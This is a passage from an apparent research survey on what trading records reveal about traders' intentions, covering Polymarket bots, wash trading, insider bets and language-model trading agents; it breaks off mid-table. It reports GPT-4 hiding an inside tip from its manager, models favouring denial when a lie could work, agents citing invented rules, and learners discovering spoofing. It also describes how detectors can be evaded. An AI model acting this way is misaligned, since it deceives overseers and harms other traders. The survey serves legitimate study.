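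The log shows both wallets' addresses, the number of shares, the amounts paid and the time. It doesn't show orders that never traded, because Polymarket matches orders on its own servers and sends only the matches to the blockchain. An investigator looking for spoofing would therefore find almost nothing there. Polymarket also broadcasts changes to its order book, and *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) uses an archive of these broadcasts that begins in April 2026. But like the public feeds of other exchanges, the broadcasts don't link a cancelled order to a wallet.

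Even completed trades are easy to misread. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that adding up the log's entries counts the money twice, because the log covers both sides of each match. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) avoids the platform's trade feed because it often mislabels buys and sells.

The blockchain also shows when a wallet made its first transaction and where its money came from. *ForesightFlow* (2026) uses both facts to look for leaked information. However, *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person can use several wallets and several people can share one.

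Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, is a regulated US exchange that requires government-issued ID. It doesn't use a blockchain, so researchers can't freely obtain its trading data, according to *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025). If a Kalshi customer makes a suspiciously well-timed bet, the exchange can find out who the customer is and where they work, but outsiders may never learn of the bet. Such a bet on Polymarket would be visible to anyone, though perhaps impossible to trace to a named person. The public estimates below all concern Polymarket.

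### Counting automated wallets

The largest count of automated traders is Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), which covers 1.65 billion trades by 2,347,464 wallets between September 2025 and August 2026. Bitquery counts a wallet as machine-run if it meets two conditions in the same month:

1. On at least one day, it placed orders in all 24 hours.
2. Its median gap between orders was under 60 seconds.

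Only 12,685 wallets passed, about one in 185, but they made most of the trades. The results depend a good deal on the details of the test:

| Version of the test | Wallets | Share of trades | Share of money traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 12,685 | 63.1% | 28.3% |
| Counts only the months in which a wallet passed | Not given | 56.5% | 23.9% |
| Times every fill instead of every order | 17,329 | Not given | 44.1% |

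Bitquery prefers orders to fills because a person can leave one large order in the book and go to sleep while other traders gradually fill it. This is sensible, but the blockchain doesn't show when an order was placed, so Bitquery uses the time of its first fill. A program that updates its quotes every second but trades only every two minutes would therefore fail the test.

The test also misses programs that rest or act slowly. A language-model agent that placed an order every five minutes, day and night, would count as human. So would a program that traded from 24 wallets, using each for one hour a day. The test could also mistake a team of people working in shifts for a program, although keeping up that pace by hand would be exhausting.

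Judging by Bitquery's figures, the test may have missed many programs. 29,240 wallets typically waited less than five seconds between orders, and at least 16,555 of them failed the test. Many of these may belong to programs that run only at certain hours, and others to people who placed a few quick bets and never came back.

Bitquery sells blockchain data and advertises its service on the same page, so it benefits from a striking result. Its totals pass some useful checks, such as closely matching another company's trading volume figures. The classification is uncertain, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable academic count to check it against.

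Knowing that a wallet is automated reveals little about its strategy. Automated wallets accounted for 55% of the money traded in the last 15 minutes before a market settled, but only 16% of the money traded more than a week before. This suggests that many of them rely on speed. In the nine days of August for which Bitquery calculated profits, automated wallets as a group lost about $473,000 before fees, while everyone else gained about $772,000.

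### Estimating wash trading

A plausible motive for wash trading on Polymarket was to receive more of a digital token that many users expected the company to issue and give to active traders. For years Polymarket charged no trading fees, so someone with several wallets could trade with themselves at almost no cost.

*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study that first appeared in November 2025, looked for wash trading in trades from November 2022 to October 2025. In one market, the researchers found that two wallets, MAY175 and MAY176, had passed the same 7,291 No shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. The 200 wallets with names beginning in "MAY" traded over 116 million shares and lost $57.86 in total.

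A search for shares that return to the same wallet would catch this pair, but other groups used long chains of wallets that never formed a closed loop. The researchers therefore looked for wallets that often close their positions and mostly trade with other wallets that do the same:

1. Give each wallet a starting score, which is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once.
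2. Average that starting score with the scores of its trading partners, giving more weight to the partners it trades with most. Repeat until the scores stop changing.
3. In each market, choose the cutoff between 0.80 and 0.99 that best separates high-scoring wallets from the rest, and flag trades between two wallets above it. If high scorers do more than 10% of their trading with outsiders at every possible cutoff, flag nothing.

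Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other both score 1. An honest market maker may also close all its positions, but it trades with ordinary customers. Suppose these customers never close a position and trade only with the market maker. The scores settle when:

- market maker = ½ × (1 + customers)
- customers = ½ × (0 + market maker)

The market maker then scores 0.67, which is safely below the lowest cutoff, and the customers score 0.33. If two such market makers did half their trading with each other, each would score 0.80. The 10% limit would still protect them unless that share reached about 95%. That is unlikely in a busy market, but it could happen in a quiet one where two honest programs are almost the only traders.

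The method flagged about a quarter of all shares ever traded on Polymarket. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the method flagged 45% of the shares traded in sports markets and 17% of those traded in election markets.

These percentages count shares rather than dollars, so they don't show that wash trades made up a quarter of the money traded. Wash traders often chose shares that cost a fraction of a cent. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, traders exchanged 326.5 million shares for only $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of those shares.

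There is no list of confirmed wash trades to test the detection method against, but transfers of money between wallets provide a partial check. Sirolly and colleagues found a network of 1,028 wallets connected by such transfers. These wallets traded shares worth $407 million and lost only $511 in total, which is very hard to explain unless their trading was coordinated. The method flagged 99.9% of the trades among them.

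But it flagged none of the trades within a group of 1,816 wallets that the researchers also believed to be wash trading. The central wallet always kept at least 3,000 shares while it traded, so it didn't appear to close its position, a tactic that anyone who has read the study could copy.

The overall estimate also depends on the cutoff. A fixed cutoff of 0.99 would flag 18% of shares, and one of 0.90 would flag 29%. For the main markets on the 2024 US presidential election, the method flagged nothing because no cutoff met the 10% limit. The research firm Chaos Labs had concluded that about a third of trading on the presidential market was probably wash trading (Fortune, 2024). *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied the Columbia method to a different selection of markets and flagged 13.8% of shares.

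Beyoud reports that the researchers say their figures are estimates and not definitive. The evidence for large amounts of wash trading is strong, but the exact share is quite uncertain.

The motive is harder to establish than the strategy. Sirolly told Beyoud that peaks in wash trading were more likely to follow rumours about a token than news about the events being traded on, which supports the explanation that the traders were seeking rewards. But Polymarket's home page ranks markets by recent volume, so someone who wanted to draw attention to a particular market could make the same trades.

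### Arbitrage and locked-in profits

Arbitrage is unusually easy to infer because the trades alone can guarantee a profit. If a trader buys a Yes share for 55 cents and the matching No share for 40 cents, the pair costs 95 cents and will pay $1 whatever happens, so it can't be a bet on the event.

The same logic works when a question has several possible answers. If three candidates are running and a Yes share in each costs 30 cents, a trader who buys one of each pays 90 cents and will receive $1, as long as one of the three candidates has to win.

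Saguillo and colleagues searched for such combinations in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped purchases that each wallet made within about an hour, counted the complete sets, and subtracted the sets' cost from their payout. By this measure, traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage. The most successful wallet made about $2 million in 4,049 transactions. The researchers describe the biggest traders as bot-like.

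Prices in a prediction market can move a lot within an hour, though. Suppose a trader buys Yes at 55 cents because she expects a candidate to win. Forty minutes later, a good poll raises Yes to 65 cents and lowers No to 35 cents. She buys No to secure her gain, and now holds a pair that cost her 90 cents. The method would count this as arbitrage, but she was betting on the candidate and could have lost money if the poll had been bad.

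Gebele and colleagues used stricter rules. Polymarket lets traders convert certain sets of No shares into cash and other shares before the event is decided. The researchers counted a conversion only if the trader had acquired the No shares in the previous ten seconds or so, and a set held until the end only if the trader had completed it within ten minutes. Their estimate for the same year was $291,424, less than 1% of the earlier one.

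The two studies partly measure different things. Gebele and colleagues left out Yes and No pairs on a single question, because Polymarket treats the two as views of one order book. These pairs account for about $10.6 million of the earlier total, but even without them the earlier estimate is about 100 times the later one. The stricter rules will miss some slow arbitrage, but they are a better guide to a trader's objective because prices have less time to change between purchases.

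Trades that appear to make a quick, guaranteed profit can be misleading. On 12 December 2025, three addresses made an estimated $381,748 from 75 conversions in seven minutes. The market price was near 50 cents immediately before and after. Gebele and colleagues excluded these trades because they looked more like coordinated transfers than ordinary arbitrage. If one owner controlled both the winning and losing wallets, the apparent profit was just a transfer between that owner's accounts.

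### Informed traders and insiders

An informed trader knows more than the market price reflects, perhaps because of careful, legal research. An insider trades on confidential information that they have no right to use. Trading records can provide evidence that someone was informed, but they rarely show where the information came from.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined every market that had settled by mid-March 2026. It looked for "longshot" bets, in which one wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, no more than 35% of these bets should win.

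| Markets | Longshot bets that won |
|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| All political markets | 25% |
| Military and defence | 51.8% |

A few surprising events could account for much of the remarkably high success rate of the military bets, even if nobody had secret information, because the bets aren't independent of each other. Before the US strike on Iran in June 2025, traders placed 19 longshot bets on an attack by that Saturday, Sunday or Monday, and one strike made all 19 winners. People inside a government could still plausibly know about an attack in advance.

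The Collective also found that 18% of wallets betting on decisions by governments and other small groups had perfect or nearly perfect records on longshots, compared with 11% in markets decided by the public. It acknowledges that a wallet with one lucky bet has a perfect record. If every wallet had placed just one longshot bet, the share with perfect records would equal the overall success rate, which was 27.6% in the small-group markets. The 18% figure is therefore weak evidence of insiders unless many of those wallets won repeatedly.

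The timing of bets is more informative. In five of the six two-hour periods before military markets closed, winning longshot bets outnumbered losing ones. But the Collective measured time back from when Polymarket settled the market, which can be some time after the event, so some of the winners may have been fast traders reacting to the first public reports.

For the June 2025 strike, the analysis excluded bets made after the attack, so the evidence is stronger. Eight wallets won $1.8 million on longshots, and four of them bought almost nothing but winning shares and sold 3% or less before the market resolved. Holding the shares suggests confidence, since many traders would have taken a profit when the price rose, but the bettor may also have been asleep. Rising tension had made an attack more likely, but the US operation used decoys, so its exact timing was hard to predict from public information.

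A second strike on Iran, in February 2026, produced a similar pattern. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir describe six newly created wallets that made about $1.2 million. One of them first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike.

The same researchers screened two years of Polymarket contracts and found more than 210,000 suspicious bets. According to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, almost 70% of these bets won, for a total profit of $143 million. But *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) explains that the screen looked partly for profitability, so the high success rate is partly due to how the researchers chose the bets.

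Most of the 20 most suspicious trades concerned the 2024 US election, according to the crypto news site Coinlive. No insider could have known how tens of millions of people would vote, so the researchers have good reason to call the trades "informed" rather than "insider". An account whose gains closely matched those attributed to a person charged in Israel ranked only 3,662nd. A regulator working down from the top of the list would have spent a long time investigating people who had only predicted the election correctly.

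*Information Leakage at Population Scale* also describes work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who compared the results of 1.72 million accounts with how each would have done if the direction of its trades had been random. They concluded that 3.14% of accounts, or about 54,000, were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. They identified only 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information, so skilled accounts seem to be far more common than suspicious ones.

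### Forecasters, copiers and insiders

Suppose a market asks whether a country will launch a strike by Friday, and the strike comes on Thursday at 22:00. Three new wallets make these invented bets:

| | Forecaster | Insider | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the bet | Saw public reports of unusual flights | Had seen the military orders | Runs a program that follows large bets by new wallets |
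| Time of purchase | 20:30 | 20:50 | 20:51 |
| Yes shares bought | 40,000 at 8 cents | 40,000 at 10 cents | 20,000 at 15 cents |
| Cost | $3,200 | $4,000 | $3,000 |

All three traders hold their shares until the market pays out. Each made a winning longshot bet within two hours of the strike. The blockchain doesn't record the information in the first row of the table. If anything, the forecaster looks the most suspicious, having bought first and at the lowest price.

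A longer record would help distinguish the three traders. The copier should trade about a minute after other wallets in market after market, and the forecaster should have some losing bets. The insider may win repeatedly on one subject and bet on nothing else. But these traders can open a new wallet for every bet, which leaves an analyst with three short records that look alike. An insider could also lose a few bets on purpose.

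Traders who copy suspected insiders make insiders harder to identify. The Collective reports that some AI bots look for signs of insider trading and alert their users to join in. An AI trading agent could find and copy such bets using only public data, and its record would then resemble an insider's. Its purchases would also push up the price and surround the original bet with similar ones. The Collective's follow-up, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), adds that if speculators can spot such bets in real time, foreign militaries and intelligence agencies can too.

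### The first US prosecution

On 23 April 2026, US prosecutors brought the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. They charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, with using classified information about an American operation in Venezuela to make about $409,881 from thirteen Polymarket trades, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). The CFTC brought its own action the same month.

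The blockchain can show thirteen well-timed trades and the profit. To prove the charge, prosecutors also have to show that Van Dyke controlled the wallet, had access to the classified information and used it to trade. None of that is in the trading record, and a forecaster could have made the same trades legally.

In late March 2026, Polymarket published new rules that prohibit trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and trading by anyone who can influence the outcome. These rules are hard to enforce against wallets without verified owners, since a banned trader can open another wallet. The BETS OFF Act, a bill in Congress, would avoid the problem of inference by banning all bets on war and government actions.

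The Collective suggests that Polymarket could instead withhold the winnings from suspicious bets until the bettor proves their identity. Statistical evidence is much better suited to deciding which bets to hold than to proving guilt, because an honest forecaster who is flagged by mistake would lose some time and privacy but still get paid.

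## What the trades of language-model agents reveal

Investigators who study a Polymarket wallet rarely find out what produced its trades. DX Research Group, the laboratory where Barton and colleagues work, built and ran both DX Terminal Pro and DXAP, a later fleet of agents that trades perpetual futures, mostly without real money. It kept the agents' settings, prompts and reasoning alongside their trades, so it can compare what an outsider would infer from the trades with what produced them.

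Some caution is sensible because the laboratory designs harnesses, and its main finding is that the harness matters more than the model's reasoning. Outsiders can get only summaries of the DXAP data. But the laboratory reports that its agents lost money, and it retracted three of its earlier results. The paper trading in DXAP had no slippage (the worse price that a real order often gets), and it liquidated losing positions later than the real exchange would. These flaws distort profits and liquidations more than they distort the agents' choices.

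### What drove the agents' choices

Leverage is the size of a position divided by the money behind it. In DXAP, an agent's leverage mostly reflected its owner's risk setting, so an outsider could be wrong to read high leverage as confidence in a trade. Each step up the five-point risk slider went with 0.425 more leverage, a difference of about 1.7 between the lowest and highest settings. When owners named a leverage in their written instructions, the agents followed it closely.

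Market volatility made almost no difference to the leverage agents used. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving before the trade. Prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the least volatile, but median leverage was 5.0 in all six. An analyst using reward inference, which assumes that behaviour is close to optimal, would probably conclude that the agents were indifferent to risk. But their owners may have chosen a middling leverage setting and expected the agents to adjust it.

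Which assets the agents traded depended heavily on a list in their prompts. It showed nine assets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three with the most trading. These made up 46.5% of the agents' new positions, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random. To separate the effect of the list from a preference for assets that are moving, Barton and colleagues compared assets on either side of the cutoff. Agents chose the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was much alike but not listed.

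This is the strongest causal evidence in the record. The agents did in a sense follow a momentum strategy, as someone who saw only the trades would conclude, but part of that strategy came from a designer's decision to show three gainers instead of four. An outsider could detect this by ranking assets by recent gains and looking for a sudden drop in purchases below some rank. A trader who simply liked rising prices would have no reason to buy far less of the fourth-ranked asset than of the third.

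Small changes to a prompt could also have large effects. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's tests before the launch of DX Terminal Pro. Moving one sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of agents' explanations that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. Another version of the prompt suggested how often agents at each activity level should hold back from trading. The agents treated these suggestions as targets, and those on the highest activity setting traded less than those on the middle one.

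The tests also produced what looked like a panic. The game periodically eliminated its weakest token and compensated the holders, so holding a token could be profitable even as its price collapsed. When this happened to a token called DOGPANTS, agents sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The crash was described before the compensation in the prompt, and the agents treated it as a reason to sell. Anyone looking only at the trades would have inferred that the sellers were frightened or were coordinating an attack on the price.

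### When the agent explains itself

An agent's written reasoning may not settle these questions. DXAP required agents to work out their liquidation distance before opening a position, which was meant to make them more careful. The liquidation distance is how far the price can move against the agent before the exchange closes the position to stop further losses. With leverage of 5, it is somewhat less than 20%.

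Agents stated the distance in only 45% of cases, and their positions were the same size when they did. Of the positions where they stated it, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues think that agents tended to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade. Stating it probably didn't cause the liquidations, since nobody assigned agents at random to do so. But a supervisor who took it as a sign of caution would have picked the riskier group.

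The settings were a much better guide. Agents that followed momentum strategies at the highest trading frequency held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. Momentum agents at lower frequencies held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

Some of the agents' explanations were false. Before the designers changed the prompt, agents in the tests justified 57% of their sell decisions with rules they had made up, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The change reduced that share to 3%. In a separate experiment, the laboratory swapped the tokens' names but kept the market data realistic. Models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when they cited only market data in their explanations.

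### Why 1,544 agents bought FEET

On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults in DX Terminal Pro bought a token called FEET within one hour. The vaults together normally made about 600 trades an hour across all twelve tokens, so this was not a coincidence. A regulator who found the same pattern on a stock exchange would want to know whether the buyers had conspired.

There are three main explanations:

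| Explanation | What would have happened | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Owners agreed to buy FEET and instructed their agents accordingly | Dated instructions, sources of the vaults' money, owners' messages |
| Herding | Early purchases raised FEET's price and volume, which led other agents to buy | The sequence of purchases, and replays with the early purchases removed |
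| Shared design | The same model and prompt template turned the same market data into the same decision | Replays with a different model or template |

The agents could not have coordinated by message, because the vaults did not communicate. Trading programs that learn can sometimes collude without messages, but this model did not change during the run. The owners could still have organised a joint purchase in a chat group. This is unusually easy to check, because DX Terminal Pro stored the owners' settings and active strategies on the blockchain, where anyone can see whether hundreds of them added "buy FEET" to their instructions that afternoon. Collusion would be hard to believe if only a few had.

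Herding and shared design are harder to separate. The system called each active agent's model 12 to 15 times an hour, so the agents together made at most about 860 decisions a minute. At the peak, they bought FEET 441 times in one minute. Unless the purchases took a while to go through, at least half of the decisions in that minute were to buy FEET. Over the whole run, only one call in 25 led to a trade.

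At that speed, 1,544 purchases would take three and a half minutes, which is less than one round of calls. We would expect such a short burst if a single event, such as a jump in price, prompted every agent as its turn came. But the agents did not all take their turns at the same time, so an agent called at 19:04 could see the purchases that others had made at 19:03, and imitation could also spread through the whole group in a few minutes. A slow build-up before the peak would make herding more likely, but the timing alone is unlikely to show which explanation is right.

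The laboratory kept the full prompt behind each decision, so it could test what caused the purchases by giving the model the same prompts again and changing one thing at a time. In an invented example, 1,000 of the prompts that led to purchases produce 800 purchases when replayed unchanged. If resetting FEET's price and volume to their levels before the rush cuts this to 150, most of the purchases depended on other agents having bought first. If a different model buys 780 times when given the original prompts, the choice of model hardly mattered.

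The unchanged replay is necessary because the model's answers are partly random. In a later test with DXAP prompts, the laboratory removed the option to stay out and ran each scenario three times. Two Qwen models changed their choice in 90% to 95% of the scenarios, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 35%. A single replay of each decision would therefore be very weak evidence.

Barton and colleagues think the rush resembled ordinary speculation, in which attention attracts more attention, and that the shared model, prompts and data probably amplified it. This seems the most plausible reading, because a shared prompt that highlights volume gives every agent the same reason to follow the crowd.

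### Similar trades from different models

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that many accounts run on the same model just because they trade alike. They asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 invented scenarios. They then removed the part of each model's answers that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and checked whether what remained was correlated across models.

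They did, and more strongly for more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, though with only 21 pairs of models, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the results suggest that accounts running on rival companies' models may trade alike without any connection between their owners.

Shared information can have the same effect. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gave every agent commentary claiming that the asset's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but only 42% to 68% did with the false commentary, depending on the model. An investigator who saw only the orders would find many accounts making the same mistake at once, and might well suspect them of manipulation.

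The reverse error is also possible, because agents on one model can trade against each other. In DX Terminal Pro, 92.9% of trades fell in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. This is a loose measure, since a period counts even if it has one sale and a hundred purchases. Still, every agent used the same model, so the disagreement must have come from their settings, instructions and existing holdings, along with some randomness in the model's answers.

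The wording of news can change which models trade. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, set up markets with five Llama, five Qwen and five Mistral agents, all using small models. Mistral agents placed 17.5% of the orders that followed an announcement of layoffs when it gave only the facts, and 57.4% when it also included explanations. Across 30 matched pairs of markets, the agents went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy than sell.

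The explanatory version was longer and differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the text mattered. In a larger follow-up on six other events, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. This again changed which models traded, although in half the events, which models gained depended on the exact wording. An order record would show a change in who was trading but not the text that caused it.

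### Identifying a model from its actions

Knowing which model an account uses would help. The closest evidence comes from web browsing rather than trading. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and look for products on Amazon. A script on each page recorded their clicks, scrolling and typing to the millisecond. The researchers turned each session into 41 measures, such as the average time between clicks, and trained a classifier to identify the model from them.

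They scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that model that are correct. The headline figure of 96% is for the easiest model to recognise, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task, far above the roughly 7% that guessing would score.

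However, the classifier works only on harnesses it was trained on. In a test with six models, F1 was about 80% when the training and test sessions used the same harness. With a different harness, it fell to between 10% and 21%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Training on both harnesses raised it to between 74% and 81%. A regulator would therefore need labelled examples from every common harness, and many traders write their own.

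Timing was the most informative evidence. Adding random delays made the original classifier less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy. The classifier also needed many recorded events to score well, averaging 27% after 10 events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

These conditions would be hard to meet with a DX Terminal Pro vault. It made about four trades a day, so 100 trades would take longer than the 21-day run. The harness also controlled when the model was called, so the timing of trades carries much less information. Agents that constantly place and cancel orders would leave far more evidence, but someone would have to test whether the method works on orders.

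Trading results are unlikely to identify the model either. When the laboratory replayed 416 DXAP scenarios with three leading models, it found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions.

### Human biases in machine trades

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that language models make some of the same mistakes as human traders, so it may be harder for investigators to recognise humans by their mistakes. They put agents running on 14 models into simulated markets for a single share. The share was always worth 14 because it paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period while cash earned 5% (0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14). The agents knew the rules and could have worked this out.

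The agents were more likely to sell when the price was above what they had paid, a pattern known as the disposition effect. The agents also expected recent price rises to continue. A recent return 10 percentage points higher raised their forecast for the next ten periods by about 6 points.

The evidence for extrapolation is more convincing than the evidence for the disposition effect. Ouyang and Sui counted each agent's first shares as having cost 14, which is also their true value. An agent with a paper gain was therefore often holding overpriced shares, which it is sensible to sell. Ouyang and Sui controlled for the agents' price forecasts, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

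The models also differed greatly. With DeepSeek V3, prices stayed almost exactly at 14, while with Llama 3.1 70B they were typically about 11 away from it. With the newer Llama 3.3 70B, they were again very close to 14. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with a similar market, tested six older models and found that all of them kept prices much closer to the true value than people did. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, prices hardly strayed from it. So no standard set of biases marks a trader as a language model, and a human-looking mistake is poor evidence that a person made the trade.

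Prompts could strengthen or weaken the biases. Ouyang and Sui made price bubbles larger by encouraging agents to follow trends, and smaller by telling them to focus on the share's true value. Trend-following trades could therefore reflect a habit the model learned in training, an owner's instruction, or a list of top gainers like the one in DXAP.

### A model that traded on a tip

In the best-known experiment on a language model's motives in trading, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional firm under pressure to perform. A coworker at the firm gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 often bought the shares and then, without having been told to lie, hid the source of its information from its own manager.

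On a real exchange, the order record would have shown only a well-timed purchase before a merger announcement. As with the bets on military strikes, the buyer could have been an insider, a good analyst or a lucky guesser. The messages the model received proved which it was. The experiment also showed that an agent may give a false answer when asked why it traded.

It was less clear why the model lied. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that the experimenters had given the model the role, the pressure and the opportunity to lie. The model might have been continuing a familiar story about a corrupt trader. Its answers were also partly random, so a single lie did not prove that it favoured lying.

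Shkolnikov repeated the reporting stage with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The trade had already happened by this stage, so the experiment did not test whether the models would make it. He measured how strongly each model favoured denying that it had received inside information, before an answer was sampled. The preference for denial was higher when the manager did not know about the tip than when the manager did, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. A general tendency to make false statements would not explain this difference, so the models were responding to whether a lie could work.

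The size of the effect depended heavily on the question's phrasing. For Gemma it was 59 points with positive phrasing and 8 with negative, and for Qwen it was 25 and 1.

He then looked for the goal behind the denials. Telling the models to maximise returns made them more likely to deny the tip when denial protected the profit, but also slightly more likely to deny it when denial would lose the profit. This part of the study was exploratory, and the models may have misunderstood the payoffs. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent is pursuing the goal in its instructions, even when its behaviour seems to fit that goal.

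### Whose objective a trace shows

Several people and a model may each have shaped a single order from a language-model agent, so asking what the trader wanted makes less sense than it does for a person trading for their own account. For example, if a DXAP agent buys the third-biggest gainer with leverage of 5, the owner's risk setting largely explains the leverage, and the designer's list helps explain why the agent bought that asset instead of the fourth-biggest gainer. The model may have contributed a general willingness to buy assets that have risen.

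The designer's influence is the easiest to overlook because it is the same in every account. Designers may also have their own interests. For example, a platform that earns a fee on each trade gains if its agents trade more. It could encourage this by moving a sentence about costs further down the prompt, and no individual account would look unusual.

Comparing accounts can help to separate these influences. If agents in the same harness behave differently, the cause is probably their owners' settings and instructions, or what they already hold. If they all share a habit, it probably comes from the harness or the model, and running the same model in another harness would help to show which. An outsider can compare agents in the same harness using public trades, provided they know which accounts those are. Testing the model in another harness requires access to the system or a very similar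 one.

Even the owner's influence on an agent's trades can be hard to identify. In DX Terminal Pro, the activity slider limited how much an agent traded, even if its owner's written strategy urged it to trade more, whereas in DXAP the written strategy often overrode the slider. The same contradictory instructions would therefore leave different traces in the two systems.

Agents can also keep following instructions that their owners have withdrawn. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Its trades were therefore good evidence of the owner's earlier wishes, but not of the current ones.

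An agent's trades may even reflect the objective of an outsider who tampered with its information. In tests reported in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), three models sold their entire position after reading one fake headline.

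## How inference holds up when traders learn and adapt

The model in DX Terminal Pro stayed the same for all 21 days of the run, so its early trades were a fair guide to its later ones. A trader that learns is harder to investigate because it can arrive at manipulation or collusion that nobody planned, its behaviour can drift until old classifiers no longer fit it, and it can adapt to the detector.

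### Manipulation that nobody specified

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) tested whether a program could discover manipulation if its designer asked only for profit. The program started with random lists of 800 actions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. It tried every list in a simulated market with 900 ordinary traders, kept the most profitable lists, and recombined and altered them to make the next batch.

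After 1,500 batches of 10,000 lists, the best list began with heavy buying, which pushed up the price. Trend-following traders kept the price rising, and the program then sold its shares at a profit.

Mizuta also ran the search with prices that the program's trades couldn't change, which is how developers usually test strategies on historical data. This time the program bought shares when they were cheap and never found the manipulative strategy, because it couldn't learn that its trades might move the price.

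This shows that a program searching for profit can discover manipulation without being told to, but not how often it would. Mizuta ran the whole experiment only once. Every list also faced the same market, with the same random numbers, so the program could in effect memorize that one market. The ordinary traders' rule could give recent price changes up to 100 times the weight of the share's true value, which made these traders unusually easy to influence.

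In *Learning Not to Spoof*, David Byrd gave a reinforcement learner a more realistic set of choices, including placing and cancelling bids. Its reward was the profit on each position it closed, minus a small cost for every message to the exchange. The simulated market had 1,010 other traders, ten of which predicted prices from the order book. Byrd had already trained a neural network to recognise a hand-written spoofing program, and used it to give each agent a spoofing score from 0 to 1:

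| Agent | Average daily profit | Average spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rules | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learner that could only buy, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learner with all the choices | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Same learner, with less reward for a higher spoofing score | $19,987 | 0.072 |

The sizes of these profits mean little outside the simulation, because Byrd's agent could reach the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, over 600 times faster than the quickest of the ten traders it exploited.

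The second and fourth agents are the most useful comparison for a regulator. Both had the same reward, but only the one that could place and cancel bids learned to spoof, so even a perfect estimate of the reward function would not have shown which agent was spoofing.

The penalised learner in the last row had a low score, but it still earned about 40 times as much as the honest agent. The traders who relied on the order book lost an average of about $86,000 a day to it and others, compared with less than $2,000 when the learner could only buy, sell or wait. The penalised learner may have found a lawful way to profit from large orders, since genuine ones also affect prices, or a kind of manipulation that the network didn't detect. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it defines spoofing by the network's score, and Byrd acknowledges that the penalty can discourage only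 what the network detects.

In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas used a mathematical model to derive conditions under which a market maker's learning algorithm will manipulate the order book. The algorithm does so more often when it is more tolerant of holding inventory. Manipulation helps it return its inventory to its target level and trade at better prices. They checked the conditions against Nasdaq data and found that real markets could allow an algorithm to learn to manipulate the book. Two such algorithms could also learn to coordinate.

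An investigator would find this agent hard to classify because it really is making markets, and spoofing is just one way it manages its inventory.

Misleading signals may also come from outside the order book. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) studies agents that use small language models to generate text. If an agent moved prices with social media posts, order data would show the trades that profited from the posts but not the posts themselves.

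### Collusion without communication

Collusion can be even harder to see, because each trader's orders may look perfectly normal. Suppose two traders both know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price. Every unit that either of them buys raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price:

| | Units each buys | Price rise | Profit per unit | Profit for each trader |
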